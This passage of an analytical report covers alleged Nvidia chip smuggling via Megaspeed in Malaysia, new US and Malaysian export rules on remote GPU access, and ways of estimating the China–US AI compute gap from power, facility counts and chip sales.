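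By then the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* recounts the allegations, which the New York Times published in October 2025. US officials visiting Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 reportedly found servers still in shipping crates when they should have been running. This could mean that there was a plan to send them elsewhere or that installation was slow.

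In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that Zenlayer, a cloud provider based in Los Angeles, had replaced Megaspeed. Zenlayer took over all 68.4 MW set aside for Megaspeed. Bridge gave no reason in its letter, but the change followed the US investigation. Bain, Bridge and Zenlayer declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Megaspeed did not respond. Nvidia declined to comment on whether it knew about the switch. Bridge's capacity stayed the same, but it is unclear what happened to the servers, and the chips in the halls may be completely different.

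Reuters later obtained records of 110 contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025. They total about US$13.3 billion, including deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists a US$122 million lease with Bridge. Another Malaysian landlord, YTL, agreed to provide 96 MW for seven years for US$897 million, or about US$1.3 million per megawatt per year. At that price, US$122 million would pay for 68.4 MW for about 16 months, so the recorded lease probably covers only part of Megaspeed's space at Bridge or runs for a short term.

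The records also list orders for 3,450 servers with H100s and 3,066 with H200s. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 52,000 H100-equivalents across all of Megaspeed's sites. One order was for 2,248 H200 servers, and a separate agreement with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, covered 2,248 "computing modules". The matching number suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers for Alibaba's use. If so, Chinese demand at Bridge's sites may not come only from ByteDance.

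Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed's suppliers fulfilled, who used the equipment or whether the parties obtained any licences they needed. The documents also do not show hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, which restricts the supply of US technology to them. It cited the risk that they would divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorised users. A listing is an administrative decision, not a court finding of smuggling. Megaspeed has previously denied wrongdoing and said it complies with export controls, and Alibaba disputes Apex's listing. Nvidia says that its policy is to comply with the controls and that it is cooperating with congressional investigations.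 None of this establishes that chips from Bridge's halls went to China.

### What the United States and Malaysia now require

Until November 2026, ByteDance could usually rent chips abroad that it could not buy. A rule in force since 19 November has largely ended this. A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

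"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 760 H100s or 330 B200s would exceed that, and Aolani's 36,000 B200s would have more than 100 times that much. The rule adds together sites that share their computing over a network, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work across buildings.

Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made contestable claims about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind. Nvidia's assurance in March may therefore not settle the legal status of the Aolani deal.

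Shipments of controlled chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Zenlayer may qualify, which would make it an easier tenant for Bridge than an Asian cloud company. It would still face the limit on computing for Chinese customers. ByteDance cannot avoid the rules by buying its own chips for MY06, because the 2023 licence requirement still covers the foreign units of companies headquartered in China, as BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May 2026.

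*美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that the new rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of social media companies and online shops, under certain conditions. ByteDance might therefore lose little if it used its Malaysian computing mainly to choose videos for TikTok's users. Its decision to move part of its 2027 Nvidia budget suggests that it wanted some of that computing for other work, such as training models. This is only modest evidence, since the licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia could have prompted the same decision.

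Suppliers and banks reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Nvidia henti hantar cip ke empat negara Asia Tenggara termasuk Malaysia* (2026). *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that lenders had slowed or paused financing for data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays or other difficulties, but Bloomberg reported no cancellations.

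Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export or tranship advanced AI chips of US origin. It has also increased its monitoring of how data centers use such chips, according to Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*, which cites the Financial Times. In November 2026 the government said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of high-performance chips.

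For now Malaysia mostly relies on advice to enforce the new US restrictions. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that operators should comply, and the government plans to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington formally communicates its requirements. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the investment authority is also advising operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven newly listed companies.

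Malaysia has trouble enforcing even this because it does not know who has the chips. On 1 December, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Johari had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers.

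## Satellite images, facility counts and chip counts: estimates of the China–US gap

An analyst who knows a data center's power but not its chips can estimate its computing like this:

AI compute = IT power × share of that power used for AI × H100-equivalents per megawatt

Chindata's reports give its IT power capacity, how much of it clients occupy, and how much of it is outside China. An analyst has to guess the share used for AI and the number of H100-equivalents per megawatt, which depends on the tenant's chips.

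Utilized capacity is the best of Chindata's measures for estimating compute. Servers draw less than full power on average, but the estimate needs no correction for this because analysts also calculate computing per megawatt from chips running at full power.

### Computing per megawatt at three sites

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, publishes estimates for individual data centers. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by VNET, one of Chindata's listed competitors. In October 2026 the campus had an estimated 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 557 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* covers a campus in Johor, Malaysia, with an estimated 473 MW and 584,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,235 per megawatt.

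Epoch treats all the power in both estimates as AI power, so the difference comes from the chips. It assumes that Ulanqab uses Huawei's Ascend 910C and that Nusajaya uses a mixture of Nvidia's H100 and newer B300. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a third site with 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or only 476 per megawatt, partly because some of its chips are the older Ascend 910B.

The Nusajaya average also combines older and newer buildings that differ widely. The first two buildings, running by the end of 2024, have about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while those that opened in 2026 have about 1,300.

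### How Epoch estimates power, chips and owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts infer power from cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and large AI sites usually have their chillers or cooling towers outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. The analysts count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat each unit can remove:

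IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method can be very inaccurate if they misidentify the equipment. They once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

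Epoch AI finds that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Ulanqab, that means a range of 158 to 309 MW. Even if all the chips are Ascend 910Cs, the site could therefore have between 88,000 and 172,000 H100-equivalents.

At Nusajaya, the analysts could also use figures from the operator, DayOne, which reported 390 MW "in service" across Johor in January 2026. Chindata used to report its capacity in much the same way. But about half of the site's estimated computing is in four buildings that still looked unfinished in April. Epoch assumes these buildings needed three months to finish and another three to reach full capacity.

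Chip types are usually less certain than power. The analysts look up which chips a company owned at the time and assume it installs them about three months after buying them. They then divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for server and network equipment.

This works less well for a landlord's site, where the owner of the chips may be unknown. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab but marks both as "speculative". VNET has described the campus as oriented towards large language models, which is good evidence of AI use but doesn't identify the tenant. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown.

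A wrong guess about the chip can distort a compute estimate more than an error in the power figure. If a hall of H100s has 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a hall of the weaker H20s has about 180. If Ulanqab used H20s, it would have about 39,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the published estimate.

Adding up the Chinese sites in Epoch's database would not give a national total, because the database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch's separate data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

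### Chindata's megawatts at 2026 rates

In June 2023, clients were using 501 MW of Chindata's capacity in China and 84 MW in Malaysia and India. The table applies the Ulanqab rate to the Chinese halls and the Nusajaya rate to the others. All results are in H100-equivalents.

| Share of power used for AI | China (501 MW × 557) | Overseas (84 MW × 1,235) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 279,000 | 104,000 | 383,000 |
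| 50% | 140,000 | 52,000 | 191,000 |
| 10% | 28,000 | 10,000 | 38,000 |

In each row, the overseas halls have 14% of the megawatts and 27% of the computing. The 27% figure holds only if clients use the same share of power for AI in both places. The overseas share of computing would be 65% if clients used 50% of their power for AI overseas and 10% in China, and 7% if those shares were reversed.

These figures are hypothetical because they combine 2023 halls with 2026 chips. Neither the Ascend 910C nor the B300 was in production in June 2023. ByteDance could still buy H800s for China then. A hall full of them would also have had about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than Epoch estimates for Ulanqab three years later. A hall of A800s would have had about 375.

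If the halls in China had used H800s and those overseas had used H100s, the overseas halls would have had 14% of both the power and the computing. The large difference in computing per megawatt therefore appeared mostly after the October 2023 rule, as Nvidia released much faster chips.

### SemiAnalysis's count of data centers

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a count of more than 1,000 facilities by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers. The firm found over 24 GW of capacity in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026, which is about 2.3 times as much. The Chinese figure leaves out about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW that companies have announced.

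The count includes data centers of every kind, and SemiAnalysis has not yet added a separate measure of AI capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the firm sells the underlying model to companies rather than publishing it. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the count.

Published estimates of China's data center capacity differ 15-fold, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Official statistics imply a much higher capacity than their own estimate. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) reports that China had 15.56 million standard racks in operation in June 2026. Chinese statistics usually define a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so these racks would total about 39 GW.

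Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity in China, or nearly 5 GW, and rents almost all of it. Chindata had 782 MW in operation in China in May 2025. Even if ByteDance had filled all of that, it would equal about a sixth of ByteDance's present total and about 3% of China's capacity.

Analysts also use other listed landlords to follow demand. GDS and VNET, the two that still trade in the United States, signed 1.3 GW of large orders in the first half of 2026. But SemiAnalysis estimates that they won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders from 2024 to 2026. An analyst needs that fraction to estimate total demand from the landlords' filings, and it comes from the private model.

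### Counting the chips

Other researchers estimate China's computing power from sales, production and smuggling, without looking at buildings. Aqib Zakaria's early 2026 estimate for ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up four sources in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
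| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the chipmakers are public companies that report their sales. The smuggling figure is much less stable. Zakaria raised the central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of one alleged $2.6 billion scheme. The figure for rented computing is the least certain and includes an allowance for undiscovered deals.

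A companion ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino also reaches 2.8 million, working from the computing that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two authors did not share their numbers beforehand. But Corvino describes his method as less precise and accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out, so the match adds only a little confidence.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It says the median would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million in the country. ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, excluding rented computing, but the two totals are not independent because Zakaria used Epoch's data on legal sales and Huawei's output.

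Trade records provide some evidence of smuggling on this scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though such records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

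Epoch AI's most recent national comparison, from October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production. It finds that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, counting chips made in China. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何映辰, 2026), adds that the country has about 18% of the chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because its chips are weaker on average. The US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap was still widening.

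Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap with the US soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. US export policy could narrow the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those chips alone would exceed ChinaTalk's total for China.

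### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a figure for "intelligent computing" (computing for AI). Wu reports that it was 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, but Wu does not give the precision of those operations, and the total means little without it. For example, an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, and far slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

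| Assumed precision | H100-equivalents in 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.1 million |
| 16-bit | 2.2 million |
| 32-bit, ordinary | 33 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible in practice, because ChinaTalk cites an Epoch estimate of only 20 million H100-equivalents for the leading chip designers worldwide. But *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's official 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS was for total computing at 32 bits, so comparing it with the new figure would be meaningless.

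At 16-bit precision, the official total is close to the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch's smuggling figures imply for the end of 2025. But the reported growth looks very fast, since it would mean that China added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in a year, or 70% of that 2 million. Officials may have started to count more sites, or may count some capacity before all the chips arrive.

Announced projects are an even worse guide. Wu reports that only 13.6% of the intelligent computing projects counted in investment figures for the first nine months of 2026 had started operating, while 71.6% were still in planning or preparation.

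### Why the gap is larger in chips than in megawatts

The United States has about 2.3 times China's data center capacity but has received about seven times as much AI computing power since 2022. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the current US advantage at nine to one.

Better chips probably explain most of the difference between the two measures. Nusajaya has 2.2 times as much computing per megawatt as Ulanqab. If that ratio held for the two countries, the US advantage in computing would be 2.3 × 2.2, or about five to one. The rest could come from American companies using more of their capacity for AI, or from the high vacancy that Everlyn and colleagues report in Chinese data centers. This explanation is rough because many American data centers still have older chips than Nusajaya does.

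The same figures help check the guess about the share of power used for AI. At the Ulanqab rate, 2 million H100-equivalents would need about 3.6 GW, or 15% of SemiAnalysis's total for China. The true share would be higher if many of the chips are H20s, which need more power for the same amount of computing. ByteDance probably uses more of its space for AI than the average tenant, so 10% seems low for Chindata's halls today, though it may have been reasonable in 2023.

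The China–US gap is even wider between the largest sites than between the national totals. Cottier and Bye (2026) find in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Ulanqab would have about 11% and Nusajaya about half, so it is important to know who uses Nusajaya.

### Whose compute an offshore site is

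Analysts can assign a data center's computing power to the country where it is located, the company that owns the chips, or the company that uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many systems are available over the cloud. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani operates for ByteDance in Malaysia would count as Malaysian by location, as Aolani's by ownership, and as Chinese by use.

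Epoch AI's import figures count chips by location, while its data on chip owners assign rented computing to the cloud company rather than the customer, according to its *FAQ*. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also excludes computing that Chinese customers rent abroad. ChinaTalk counts this rented computing as Chinese, and it makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total.

SemiAnalysis counts overseas leasing separately from its 24 GW for China. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies' leased capacity abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud providers. The forecast predates the US rule of November 2026, which requires licences for many such arrangements.

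Counting rented computing toward the user's country would noticeably narrow the gap between China and the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad is about 5% of the 20 million worldwide. Adding this to China's 10% share would reduce the US advantage from about seven to one to about five to one, or slightly less if some of the rented chips are in the United States.

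Counting chips by use is better for judging what ByteDance can train and run today, while location is the better basis for judging what China would still have if the United States cut off access to rented chips. The new licence rule makes that second question a practical one.
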